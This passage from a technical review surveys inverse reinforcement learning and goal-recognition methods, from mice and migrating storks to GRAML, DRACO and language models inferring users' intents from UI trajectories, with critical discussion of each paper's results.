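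The phases are closer to the skills that other methods segment from demonstrations than to goals. Moving an arm towards a cup and moving it away usually serve different aims, yet PRISM puts both movements in one class. "Idle" describes small adjustments and need not correspond to any aim. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the results show discrete goal switching in artificial agents as well as biological ones. But people were controlling the robot, and PRISM assumes discrete goals, so it would divide the demonstrations into four classes even if the operators' goals were not discrete.

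### How many goals, and what to call them

The models differ in how many goals they assign to the thirsty mice. HIQL has two, the number selected by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. SWIRL's predictions improved up to four goals, but the fourth mainly split exploration into two similar maps, so Ke and colleagues kept three. Sheng and colleagues also chose three, partly to match SWIRL, and write that the gains level off from four. However, their scores keep rising, from −0.65 with three goals to −0.59, −0.55 and −0.52 with four, five and six. Zhu and colleagues defend choosing the number by hand on the grounds that it lets researchers decide how finely to describe behaviour. That is reasonable, but the number then depends on the researchers' purpose as much as on the mice's behaviour.

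Exploration is the least certain of the three goals. Sheng and colleagues write that dynamic IRL and SWIRL both found the same three goals as PRISM, but dynamic IRL found an explore map only in the mice that were not thirsty. The explore policy is also the least decisive, as one would expect if it collected behaviour that the other two goals failed to explain. All four models pool data across mice, so some apparent exploration could be particular animals turning less consistently.

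The researchers choose the goals' names after seeing the maps, and a name can imply something the data do not support. Zhu and colleagues call the goal that leads back to the entrance "tired", while the other three papers call it "home". Nobody measured how tired the mice were, and a mouse that leaves the port might instead be passing the time until the port works again.

A change of reward function does not always mean a change of goal. Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to nine thirsty mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The rewarded spout changed once a mouse was choosing well. HIQL found three "intentions", named exploitation, disengaged and exploration, in which the mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time. In exploitation, a mouse tended to stay with a spout that had just given water and leave one that had not. In exploration, it tended to switch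 spouts whether or not the last one had given water. The mice presumably wanted water throughout, so the three reward functions are better understood as different strategies for getting it.

The same could be true in the maze. A mouse with one lasting goal, to drink as often as the port allows, might go to the port, wander off and return. A model without enough memory would infer that the mouse was switching between the goals of getting water and exploring. Changing the delay at the port from 90 seconds to five minutes would help distinguish these explanations. If the mice learned the new delay and stayed away longer, their wandering would look like part of a plan to get water. If they came back as soon as before, a separate urge to explore or go home would be more plausible.

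## Migrating storks: separating different goals from different consistency

The maze models pooled the recordings of all the mice, so they could not distinguish a mouse that wanted to explore from one that wanted water but turned less consistently. The same problem arises whenever a method sorts trajectories into groups, since two paths can differ because the agents have different goals or because they share a goal and one chooses less consistently.

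Suppose everyone in the station concourse wants exit A or exit B, and some travellers step toward their exit 90% of the time and others only 60%. One traveller takes ten steps, six toward A and four toward B. An algorithm that compares the shapes of paths would probably group her separately from the people who walk straight to A. A method that groups travellers by reward function, but assumes everyone is 90% consistent, would either assign her to exit A at odds of 81 to 1, which is far too confident, or wrongly add a third reward function that values the two exits about equally.

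An observer who allows for differences in both goals and consistency compares four combinations. If all four start out equally likely, their probabilities after the ten steps are as follows.

| | 90% consistent | 60% consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Wants exit A | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Wants exit B | less than 0.001 | 0.30 |

The traveller is almost certainly one of the less consistent ones, and she wants exit A with a probability of about 0.7.

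In an experiment by Qiao and Beling, grouping agents by their inferred reward functions separated agents that had the same task. Simulated interviewers saw job applicants one at a time and tried to hire the best one. In one test, each interviewer rejected a fixed number of applicants, then hired the next one who beat all the earlier ones. Three groups of 100 interviewers differed only in that number, apart from some random variation. The clusters' agreement with the true groups was 0.69 after 11 hiring rounds per interviewer and 1.00, or perfect agreement, after 81. Since all the interviewers had the same task, the differences between their inferred reward functions reflected how they searched.

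### Crossing rewards with temperatures

Earlier mixture models assume that each trajectory comes from one of several reward functions, and infer the functions and the groups of trajectories together. One of these, by Choi and Kim (2012), gives all agents the same fixed temperature. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) also lets the temperature vary. (It is unrelated to TRAIL, the embedding of rats' movements.) Every trajectory belongs to one of K reward classes and one of H temperature classes, giving K × H combinations. The temperature classes are the same for every reward class, so the model can represent both a direct and an erratic traveller to the same exit.

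For each combination, the algorithm first works out how an agent with reward function r and temperature τ would behave. It solves the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp( [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)] / τ )

The expression in square brackets is Q(s, a), so V(s) has the same definition as in maximum-entropy IRL. It gives the agent credit for keeping its choices varied, and τ sets how much. With two actions worth 2 and 0 and a temperature of 1, V(s) is 2.13 instead of 2. The equation has exactly one solution, and the Boltzmann policy follows from it:

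π(a | s) = exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ )

If ω_kh is the share of trajectories in reward class k and temperature class h, the probability of a trajectory is

P(trajectory) = Σ_k Σ_h ω_kh μ(s_0) Π_t π_kh(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where μ gives the probability of each starting state. The sum is outside the product because an agent keeps the same reward function and temperature for the whole trajectory, unlike the mice in the maze models.

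The fitting procedure is a version of EM, which the maze models also used. It calculates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each combination, as in the traveller's table, and averages these probabilities to update the shares ω_kh. It then adjusts each reward function, weighting each trajectory by its probability of belonging to that class, and searches a range of values for each temperature. The algorithm accepts a change only if it does not worsen the fit by more than rounding error. Zhu and colleagues start from many initial guesses and keep the best fit.

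They choose K and H with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower values are better:

BIC = −2 log L + d log n, where d = K(p − 1) + H + KH − 1

L is the likelihood of the data, n is the number of trajectories and d is the number of free parameters. Each reward function is a weighted sum of p features. It has only p − 1 free parameters because the model fixes the overall size of the rewards.

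### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The model has to fix the size of the rewards because multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same positive number c leaves the policy unchanged. To see this, suppose that V solves the soft Bellman equation for r and τ. Replace r with cr and τ with cτ, and try cV as the solution:

cτ log Σ_a exp( [c r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) c V(s′)] / (cτ) ) = c × τ log Σ_a exp( [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)] / τ ) = c V(s)

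Multiplying the reward and the temperature τ by the same positive constant c also multiplies Q and V by c. The new policy is exp([cQ − cV] / (cτ)), which equals the original because c cancels. A stork that cares twice as much about reaching Spain, but chooses with twice the temperature, therefore behaves exactly like the original stork. An observer can learn only the ratio of reward to temperature, so a "high temperature" may equally well mean a weak preference.

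Reward shaping is another source of ambiguity, and the arbitrary numbers h(s) in the syllable example were a case of it. It takes its name from the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent that is learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some additions never change the best policy. Pick any number v(s) for each state and set

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

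Each step adds v of the current state to the agent's reward and subtracts the discounted v of the next state. The following step adds that amount back. Over a long trajectory, all the v terms cancel except v of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that when the temperature is fixed, these additions are the only changes to the reward that leave a soft policy the same. The stork model has 7,893 places and nine actions, so an unrestricted reward function consists of 71,037 numbers. Knowing the policy perfectly would fix 63,144 of them and leave 7,893 free, one for each place.

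How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward function is used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that it is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. The reward functions that fit the storks' behaviour all make the same predictions in the present environment, but their predictions can differ in a changed one. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments determines that function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea for several agents that share a reward function but face different dynamics or discount rates.

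With only one environment, Zhu and colleagues choose one reward function by convention. In the stork model, the rewards of the nine actions must average zero in every place, which removes shaping, and the squared rewards must average 1 overall, which removes scaling. This convention turns a reward for being in Spain into a reward for moves that lead towards Spain.

Zhu and colleagues prove that no mixture with one shared temperature and the same number of components can reproduce a crossed mixture, given long enough trajectories. The proof depends on the size convention, which requires all reward functions to have the same size. If their sizes could vary, a model with a single temperature of 1 could reproduce any crossed mixture exactly, by using r_k / τ_h as the reward function for each combination. Compared with such a model, the crossed mixture needs fewer parameters and makes clear which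 groups share a preference.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem states when the distribution of trajectories determines the number of classes, the reward functions, the temperatures and the shares. The observer must know the dynamics, the discount factor and the starting probabilities, and an agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The reward functions must all differ, the temperatures must all differ, and every combination of reward function and temperature must contain some trajectories.

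By the theorem, the classes can be recovered up to relabelling, so their numbering is arbitrary. Four reward classes and three temperature classes can be numbered in 4! × 3! = 144 ways, all of which fit any data equally well.

The proof relies on each agent staying in its class. Over a long enough trajectory, the frequency of each action in each state reveals the agent's policy. Under the normalisation, that policy determines one reward function and one temperature. The proportion of trajectories that follow each policy gives each class's share.

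Trajectories of 2KH|S| − 1 steps are long enough for the theorem to apply, where |S| is the number of states. For the storks this is 189,431 daily steps, or about 519 years, while the real trajectories average 74 steps. Shorter trajectories may also work, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Three of the 12 combinations in the fitted stork model are also practically empty, which breaks another condition. This is probably less serious, because in a simulation with one empty combination, the algorithm gave that combination an average share of only 0.002 and still recovered the reward functions well.

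### Simulated agents with known classes

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on agents in a grid of 80 squares, with two reward functions that favoured opposite corners and temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, to measure how well the inferred groups matched the true ones. After training on 300 trajectories, the average score on new trajectories was 0.34 when each had 10 steps, 0.56 with 100 steps and 0.97 with 1,000. More trajectories did not make up for short ones. With 10-step trajectories, increasing the number used for training from 50 to 300 more than halved the error in the reward functions but raised the score only from 0.32 to 0.34.

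In a comparison using 1,000 steps, the crossed model scored 0.97 and a mixture of four equal-sized reward functions with one temperature scored 0.50. The average error in the rewards, whose typical size is 1, was 0.02 for the crossed model and 0.71 for the mixture. But their held-out log-likelihoods differed by only about 0.002 per action, so a model can predict individual steps almost as well as the correct one and still be badly wrong about what the agents want.

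With three reward functions and two temperatures, longer trajectories made the inferred rewards less accurate. The average error rose from 0.07 with 100 steps to 0.18 with 2,000, and it varied greatly between runs. The most likely explanation is that the algorithm sometimes settled on a poor solution. The stork model, which has four reward functions, carries the same risk.

In simulations with 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, BIC selected the correct K and H in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting, and every error was one class too many. The simulated agents were barely predictable, with a log-likelihood of −2.17 per action, compared with −2.20 for random choice among nine actions. Storks are more regular, so 74 days of stork movement probably contain more information than 74 simulated steps. A simulation with the storks' map, fitted classes and trajectory lengths would show how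 reliable the stork groups are.

### 140 autumn migrations

The data come from white storks that researchers tagged as nestlings in south-west Germany. Zhu and colleagues used the GPS position nearest noon on each day from August to October in the years 2013 to 2023. Each trajectory covers one bird's autumn in one year, and 79 birds provided 140 trajectories.

A state is a square of 20 by 20 kilometres. An action is one of eight compass directions or "stay", meaning the bird is in the same square the next day. The dynamics describe how far a bird is likely to get in a day, and the researchers estimated them from all the birds together. The reward function has five features: the expected east–west and north–south position on the next day, the squares of these positions, and whether the bird stays. The reward function can therefore represent a preference for some latitude or longitude, but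 not for a particular rubbish dump where storks feed.

BIC selected four reward classes and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). The table assigns each bird-year to its most probable combination.

| Reward class | Typical movement | Bird-years at low, medium and high temperature | Average age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct flight south-west | 17, 4, 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | South-west, with more stops | 0, 5, 40 | 0.96 |
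| 3 | Staying in the north | 7, 44, 15 | 2.40 |
| 4 | Farther south, some across the Sahara | 0, 0, 6 | 1.02 |

The best model with a single temperature had a BIC 179 points higher, which looks like strong evidence for more than one temperature. Because that model's reward functions all had to have the same size, the gap shows only that the storks differ in the ratio of preference to randomness. There is less evidence on whether the same three temperatures occur in every reward class. Giving each reward class only its most common temperature would match the assignment of 107 of the 140 bird-years. A model with five reward classes, each with its own temperature, would need 29 parameters, compared with 30 for the selected model, but Zhu and colleagues did not fit one.

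The number of reward classes is also uncertain. A model with three reward classes and three temperatures had a BIC only 1.75 points higher, which corresponds to odds of roughly 2.4 to 1 in favour of four classes. This comparison treats each bird-year as one observation. Counting each of the 10,343 daily moves instead would increase the penalty enough to favour three classes over four.

### What a high temperature could mean

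Within the first three reward classes, storks with higher temperatures flew less direct routes and changed direction more. This pattern is close to what temperature means in the model, and the temperatures and flight measures come from the same tracks, so the pattern is not independent evidence.

Zhu and colleagues also ranked birds within each reward class by how far along the route they were on each date. Storks with higher temperatures tended to be farther ahead. Going from the lowest to the highest temperature corresponded to moving up about a quarter of the ranking, although the confidence interval was wide. The paper relates this to a 2018 study by Flack and colleagues, who tracked a flock of 27 young storks. Birds at the front circled less regularly in rising air, apparently searching for the best lift, while those behind used the leaders' movements as a guide. On this reading, storks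 with high temperatures would be exploring and those with low temperatures following, so the difference in temperature would not reflect error.

The stork model can't be used to test this explanation directly, because birds circle in rising air over minutes and the model uses one position a day. The ranking also compares birds on the same date whether or not they flew together. There is also a simpler explanation. In the first three classes, storks with higher temperatures stayed put less often, and birds that stop less will tend to be farther ahead.

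A change of goal could also produce a high temperature estimate. The model assumes that a bird's reward function and temperature stay fixed from August to October. A stork that feeds in one area for three weeks and then flies straight to Spain may pursue each goal consistently, but because the model's policy depends only on the bird's location, it can only represent the day of departure as random. This could explain some of the 40 high-temperature bird-years in class 2, where storks headed south-west with frequent stops.

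### Age, preference and opportunity

The algorithm did not receive the birds' ages, so age is a useful independent check on the classes. With each additional year of age, the probability of belonging to class 1 (direct flight south-west) fell by 5.5 percentage points and the probability of belonging to class 3 (staying in the north) rose by 10.8 points, after adjusting for calendar year and sex. In 2025, Andrade and colleagues found a similar pattern in Portuguese storks, of which 98% migrated to Africa in their first year, 67% in their second and 33% in their third. The fitted classes therefore reflect a real difference between younger and older storks.

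We can't tell whether this is a difference in goals, because nobody knows what any of these birds was trying to do. Zhu and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, the dominance hypothesis, which holds that older birds can stay because they win the competition for local food. They cite a 2024 study by Martins and colleagues, in which adult storks at landfills ate nearly four times as many units of food as young ones in the main feeding areas.

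If this explanation is correct, old and young storks may want the same thing but have different opportunities to get it. TRAIL-IRL can't represent this, because it assumes that all birds share one known environment, and its states record only a bird's location. It also assumes that the birds act on correct beliefs about that environment. It would therefore assign different reward classes to a young stork that leaves Germany because adults keep it away from the food and an old one that stays because it can eat there, even if both were only looking for food.

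## Recognising goals absent from the training data

The stork model has four reward classes, and it would assign any new bird to one of them, even a bird heading somewhere no stork in the data had visited. Most recognisers that learn from labelled trajectories have the same limitation. Suppose the station concourse gets a third exit, C, down a side corridor. A neural network that learned to tell exit A from exit B has one output for each, so it can never predict C. Adding a third output is not enough, because its weights start out random and the network has to learn them from trajectories that lead to C. The earlier layers may need retraining too, because they may have learned to ignore sideways steps, which never helped to separate A from B.

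Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, partly avoid the problem by predicting facts instead of goals. Their block-stacking puzzle has up to 22 blocks and 506 possible facts, such as "F is on C", and a goal is a set of these facts. Their network, GRNet, takes the names of the observed actions as input and gives each fact a score from 0 to 1. A candidate goal's score is the sum of its facts' scores. In their worked example, someone stacks C on B and picks up F. "C is on B" scores 1.000 and "F is on C" scores 0.017, so the goal made up of these two facts scores 1.017.

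GRNet therefore needs no retraining for a new goal that combines known facts, but adding a 23rd block would require it. Summing the scores of a goal's facts also favours long goals, since a candidate that contains all the facts of another can never score lower. Training GRNet requires a large set of solved problems, which Chiari and colleagues generated with a planner.

### One policy for each goal

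An observer can also work out how an agent would behave under each candidate goal and check which behaviour the trajectory resembles. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called GRAQL. For each goal, a simulated agent earns 100 for reaching it and nothing otherwise. By trial and error it fills in a table of Q(s, a). GRAQL then compares the observed actions with every table. One comparison adds up the values of the observed actions and picks the goal with the highest total. Another first turns each table into a policy:

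π_g(a | s) = Q_g(s, a) / Σ Q_g(s, a′)

This policy has no temperature, and it models the agent as much less consistent than the simulated agent is. In the concourse, a step away from exit A delays the reward by two steps. With GRAQL's discount factor of 0.9, that step is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times as much as a step toward A, so the step toward A gets a probability of only 1 / 1.81 = 0.55. GRAQL can still rank the goals correctly, but their probabilities will be close together.

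Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, replace the tables with neural networks, which can handle camera images and the continuous movements of a robot arm. Their method, DRACO, trains one policy per goal in a simulator, with a penalty that shrinks as the agent gets nearer to the goal. In each state the policy has a mean action μ and a standard deviation σ. One of DRACO's measures is how far the observed actions lie from the means, in standard deviations:

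Δ(O, π_g) = average over the observed steps of |a_i − μ_g(s_i)| / σ_g(s_i)

The goal with the smallest average is the most likely. In tests on small grids, DRACO's scores for the true goal and the other candidates differed by 71% on average, compared with 9% for GRAQL. But on a grid with lava, where the observer saw 10% of the steps, DRACO picked the right goal in only six problems out of ten, although it typically gave its top goal about five times the probability of the next.

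DRACO and GRAQL both have to train a new policy whenever a new goal appears. In the tests by Nageris and colleagues, training took about 14 minutes on average for DRACO and 18 hours for GRAQL.

### Three phases

*ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "online dynamic goal recognition" for the problem of recognising goals when the list of goals changes. It divides the problem into three phases according to what the observer has received.

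1. In the domain learning phase, the observer knows the possible states and actions but not the goals.
2. In the goal adaptation phase, a list of candidate goals arrives and the observer prepares to recognise them.
3. In the inference phase, a trajectory arrives and the observer names the goal.

When the list of candidate goals changes, the observer repeats the adaptation phase but not the domain learning. In the paper's example, a conference visitor has a day off, and the candidate goals are first towns in Massachusetts, then attractions in Amherst, and finally exhibits in one of the town's museums.

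GRAQL and DRACO do nearly all their computation in the adaptation phase, so every new list of goals causes a long delay. It would be better to do the heavy computation during domain learning, which happens only once. Shamir and colleagues tried this by learning Q-tables for a few base goals and blending them into tables for new goals, giving more weight to nearer base goals. They demonstrated it on a grid without obstacles. Distance would be a poorer guide on a grid with walls, because two neighbouring squares can require quite different routes.

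*General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) instead trains a single goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input along with the state. In a maze with four rooms, this policy needed about 2 million training updates to reach goals anywhere in the maze. A policy for one fixed goal needed 200,000 to 300,000 updates in one run, and in another it had not converged after 2 million. Even if every fixed-goal policy trained as quickly as in the first run, the goal-conditioned policy would need fewer updates in total once there were more than about ten goals. These results measure how well the policies reach goals, not how well an observer can use them to recognise goals.

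### How GRAML compares trajectories

*GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) uses metric learning, in which a network learns a measure of distance, instead of comparing actions with policies. Its embedding places trajectories to the same goal close together and trajectories to different goals far apart. GRAML is trained on the goals themselves, whereas unsupervised embeddings such as BAMS pull together moments from the same recording, whatever the animal was doing.

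During domain learning, GRAML chooses a set of base goals and trains simulated agents to reach them. It then generates pairs of trajectories, labelled y = 1 if both lead to the same goal and y = 0 otherwise. GRAML randomly removes the ends of trajectories or scattered steps within them so that the network learns to handle incomplete observations.

The two trajectories in a pair go through twin LSTM networks. These are recurrent networks, like the one in PRISM, and each step of their input consists of a state and an action. The twins have identical weights, so they are really one network applied twice. Its final summaries of the two trajectories are the embeddings v¹ and v², and their similarity is

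ŷ = exp(−Σ_i |v¹_i − v²_i|)

The sum is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate. For the vectors (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.1) it is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the similarity is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for distant ones.

Training reduces the binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

If the two trajectories in the example lead to the same goal, the loss is −log 0.61 = 0.5, which is the distance between them. If they lead to different goals, the loss is −log 0.39 = 0.93. Training therefore pulls same-goal pairs together at a steady rate and pushes different-goal pairs apart, strongly when they are close and hardly at all once they are a few units apart.

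This loss is a problem for trajectories that have just begun. Two travellers who want different exits may take exactly the same first three steps. Because the twin networks share their weights, identical inputs always produce identical embeddings and a similarity of 1, which makes the loss on a different-goal pair infinite. An output of 0.5 would represent the uncertainty correctly, but GRAML's similarity formula can't produce it for identical embeddings.

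In the adaptation phase, GRAML needs at least one example trajectory for each new goal, but it does not retrain the network. When it receives a trajectory to identify, it cuts the examples to the same length and embeds everything. It then picks the goal whose s examples are on average most similar to the observed trajectory:

g* = argmax_g (1/s) Σ_j similarity(v_g^j, v)

If the observed trajectory has the embedding (0.2, 0.5), the example for exit A has (0.3, 0.1) and the example for the new exit C has (0.9, 0.4), the trajectory's similarity is 0.61 to the example for A and 0.45 to the example for C, so GRAML chooses A.

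### Where the examples come from

GRAML has two variants. BG-GRAML trains a separate agent for each base goal and gets its examples of new goals from an expert or a planner. GC-GRAML trains one goal-conditioned policy and uses it to generate the examples, so the only external input it needs is the new goals.

In a simulated car park, GC-GRAML was consistently more accurate than BG-GRAML. But GC-GRAML had 20 base goals and BG-GRAML had five, and Shamir and Mirsky show in the same environment that BG-GRAML improves with more base goals. The comparison therefore doesn't show that generating examples with a policy is better in itself. It does reflect a practical advantage, since GC-GRAML can add base goals without extra training steps, while BG-GRAML has to train another agent for each.

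The choice of base goals limits both variants. If no training trajectory passes through some part of the environment, the network may fail to recognise goals there. The embedding can at least sometimes handle different routes to the same goal. In a maze, GRAML placed trajectories to one corner close together even though the routes looked quite different. This kind of variation caused problems for the block-stacking recogniser tested by Abdelwahed and colleagues.

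### Accuracy and running time

Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML in six simulated environments: two grids (Minigrid), two mazes with continuous movement (PointMaze), a car park (Parking) and a robot arm that reaches for a point (Panda Reach). Each environment had about 200 recognition problems with three to nine candidate goals, and GRAML had one example per goal. The agents were deliberately imperfect, and the observer saw 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the trajectory, either from the start or as a random selection of steps.

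The table shows part of the results. The first number in each cell is GRAML's accuracy, and the second is the accuracy of the method it was compared with. GC-DRACO is a version of DRACO with a single goal-conditioned policy.

| Environment | Methods | First 30% | First 70% | Random 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | BG-GRAML, GRAQL | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.66 | 0.82, 0.90 |
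| PointMaze | BG-GRAML, DRACO | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.84 |
| Parking | GC-GRAML, GC-DRACO | 0.43, 0.42 | 0.76, 0.54 | 0.84, 0.55 | 0.89, 0.71 |
| Panda Reach | GC-GRAML, GC-DRACO | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.82, 0.79 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.92, 0.95 |

GRAML did worse than GRAQL in all seven Minigrid settings and worse than DRACO in five of the seven PointMaze settings. Most of the gaps are small compared with the standard deviation across problems, which was about 0.2. The loss function may explain part of the deficit in Minigrid, where agents start from the same square and choose among a few actions, so many trajectories begin identically. It can't explain the gap at 100% observability, when every trajectory has reached its goal. GRAQL probably does better there because it trained on exactly the goals in the test.

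GRAML's clearest win was in Parking, but the baseline there was GC-DRACO. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) later tested the original DRACO, which uses a separate policy for each goal, in the same environment. When the observer saw the start of the trajectory, DRACO scored 0.95 to 1.00 at every level of visibility, compared with 0.78 to 0.93 for BG-GRAML and 0.54 to 0.85 for GC-GRAML. BG-GRAML usually beat GC-GRAML, the reverse of the earlier result. DRACO also did better in the maze with an obstacle, while GRAML mostly led in the maze with four rooms. GC-DRACO was a weak baseline, scoring 0.219 in the four rooms whether it saw 30% or 100% of the trajectory, about what guessing among five goals would give.

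GRAML's advantage is how quickly it adapts to new goals. Shamir and Mirsky allowed two hours for adapting to a new list of goals, and GRAQL, DRACO and GC-DRACO all exceeded the limit. DRACO needed ten hours for five goals in Parking. GC-GRAML took 36 seconds in Parking and 87 seconds for the robot arm. BG-GRAML's reported adaptation time is zero, which assumes that an expert has already supplied the examples. A planner took an average of 75 seconds per goal to produce them in the grids. Naming the goal after adaptation took 0.03 to 5.3 seconds with GRAML and 0.04 to 2.6 seconds with the other methods.

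GC-DRACO's times are puzzling, because it learns its policy before it receives the goals and should need little computation afterwards. It still takes less time than DRACO and GRAQL, which matters most when the list of goals changes often. If the same five goals stayed in use for a year, DRACO's higher accuracy would justify ten hours of training.

### New goals as text

Recognisers that use a planner never had a fixed list, because they can analyse any goal that someone writes in their formal language. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, do this with landmarks, which are facts or actions that no plan for the goal can avoid. An agent that wants block C on block B, for example, has to stack C on B at some point unless it is already there. The recogniser works out the landmarks of each candidate goal from a formal model of the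 domain, which lists the conditions and effects of every action. In its simplest form, it scores a goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already achieved:

score(G, O) = (landmarks of G observed) / (all landmarks of G)

If the observer has seen three of the four landmarks for one tower and two of the five for another, the towers score 0.75 and 0.4. Recognising a new goal requires no training or examples, but someone has to write the model.

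Language models also accept any goal described in writing. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them against the landmark recogniser. "Zero-shot" means that the models received no solved examples or extra training. The problems came from four planning domains: block stacking, campus activities, truck deliveries and robots moving containers in a dock. Each prompt contained the formal model, the starting state, the candidate goals (14.5 on average) and some of the agent's actions. The language model had to give every goal a probability, list the goals tied for first place and then explain its answer.

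The table gives accuracy and precision in per cent. An answer counts as accurate if the true goal is among those listed, so listing many goals makes an answer more likely to count as accurate. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit by the number of goals listed.

| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45, 39 | 67, 28 | 47, 15 | 44, 16 |
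| 50% | 69, 64 | 77, 54 | 45, 32 | 36, 23 |
| 100% | 99, 89 | 97, 94 | 79, 66 | 45, 32 |

With few actions visible, GPT-OSS had higher accuracy than the landmark recogniser only because it listed 4.9 goals on average, compared with the recogniser's 1.3. Its precision was lower than the recogniser's until the whole plan was visible, and then it was slightly higher. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned an empty or unusable answer, and its accuracy never rose above 25%.

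GPT-4o must make some use of additional actions, although much less than the landmark recogniser does. It was as accurate with 10% of the actions as with all of them, even though the number of goals it listed fell from 4.1 to 1.8. Gusmão and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the constant accuracy that GPT-4o relies on background knowledge and fails to use new evidence.

It is also surprising that GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time of the experiments. This may be because GPT-OSS reasoned more. It produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, little more than GPT-4o needed for its answer. The prompt also asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to choose them immediately. The results may therefore depend more on how much the models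 reasoned than on how well they can recognise goals. Gusmão and colleagues propose putting the reasoning first in a future test.

The prompt also failed to mention that some actions might be missing. A plan with gaps can look impossible, for instance when a block moves without being picked up. Qwen sometimes answered that the sequence was impossible and stopped, and GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same probability for this reason. Adding a sentence about missing actions to the prompt might have prevented some of these errors.

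The goals in this test may not have been new to the models, since block stacking is a standard example in textbooks and papers. Earlier studies found that language models plan much worse when researchers replace the familiar names of actions and objects. Gusmão and colleagues did not test goal recognition with the names replaced.

### Stating a user's intent from screens

All the methods so far choose the goal from a list. People use phones and websites for far too many goals to list, so *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues at Google, 2025) has language models write the goal as a sentence. It uses datasets in which people carried out written instructions on websites or Android phones, with each trajectory consisting of screenshots and actions such as clicks. The datasets are meant for training agents to turn an instruction into actions, but here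 the model is given the trajectory and has to write the instruction.

Two sentences count as a match if any reasonable way of carrying out either one would also carry out the other. "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh" is only a partial match for "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh", since buying a later ticket would carry out the first but not the second.

To measure human performance, two language researchers each described 50 web and 50 phone trajectories. Their descriptions matched the original instructions in 80% of the web cases and 76% of the phone cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro's matched in 58% of the web cases and 57% of the phone cases, and GPT-4's in 44% and 59%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

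The human results on the phone trajectories show why a score of 100% is unattainable. The two researchers agreed with each other in 94% of cases, far more often than they matched the instructions. One instruction was to turn on WiFi that was already on. The user opened the settings and had nothing left to do, so an observer would reasonably conclude that the goal was to see the settings. Even a better model could not have told the two goals apart, because the trajectory didn't contain the information needed to distinguish them.

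In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) wanted a model small enough to run on a phone, so that the screenshots never have to leave the device. Small models did poorly when given an entire trajectory at once, so the researchers split the work into two stages.

In the first stage, a small model summarises each step. It receives the step's screenshot and action, along with the steps immediately before and after, and lists the relevant on-screen details and what the user did. The model tended to speculate about the user's intentions, so the prompt includes a separate field for speculation, which the software deletes.

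In the second stage, a fine-tuned small model reads all the summaries and writes the intent in a sentence. The original instructions in the training data often contained details that the summaries had missed, and a model trained on such pairs learns to make details up. Before training, Cohen and colleagues therefore used a large model to remove from each instruction whatever the summaries did not support.

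The results were scored by splitting the true and predicted intents into single facts. Precision is the share of predicted facts that are true, recall is the share of true facts that the prediction includes, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Web F1 | Phone F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, step-by-step prompt | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, fine-tuned on whole trajectories | 0.653 | 0.611 |
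| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step-by-step prompt | 0.730 | 0.634 |

With two stages, the small model did about as well as the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its lead of 0.022 on the web data is not much larger than the standard deviation from repeating the scoring, which was 0.016. The improvement over the other ways of using the small model is much clearer on the web than on phones. Part of the difference comes from the phone instructions, which nobody had checked against the trajectories. When experts wrote new descriptions for 100 phone trajectories, the two-stage score on those examples rose from 0.596 to 0.701.

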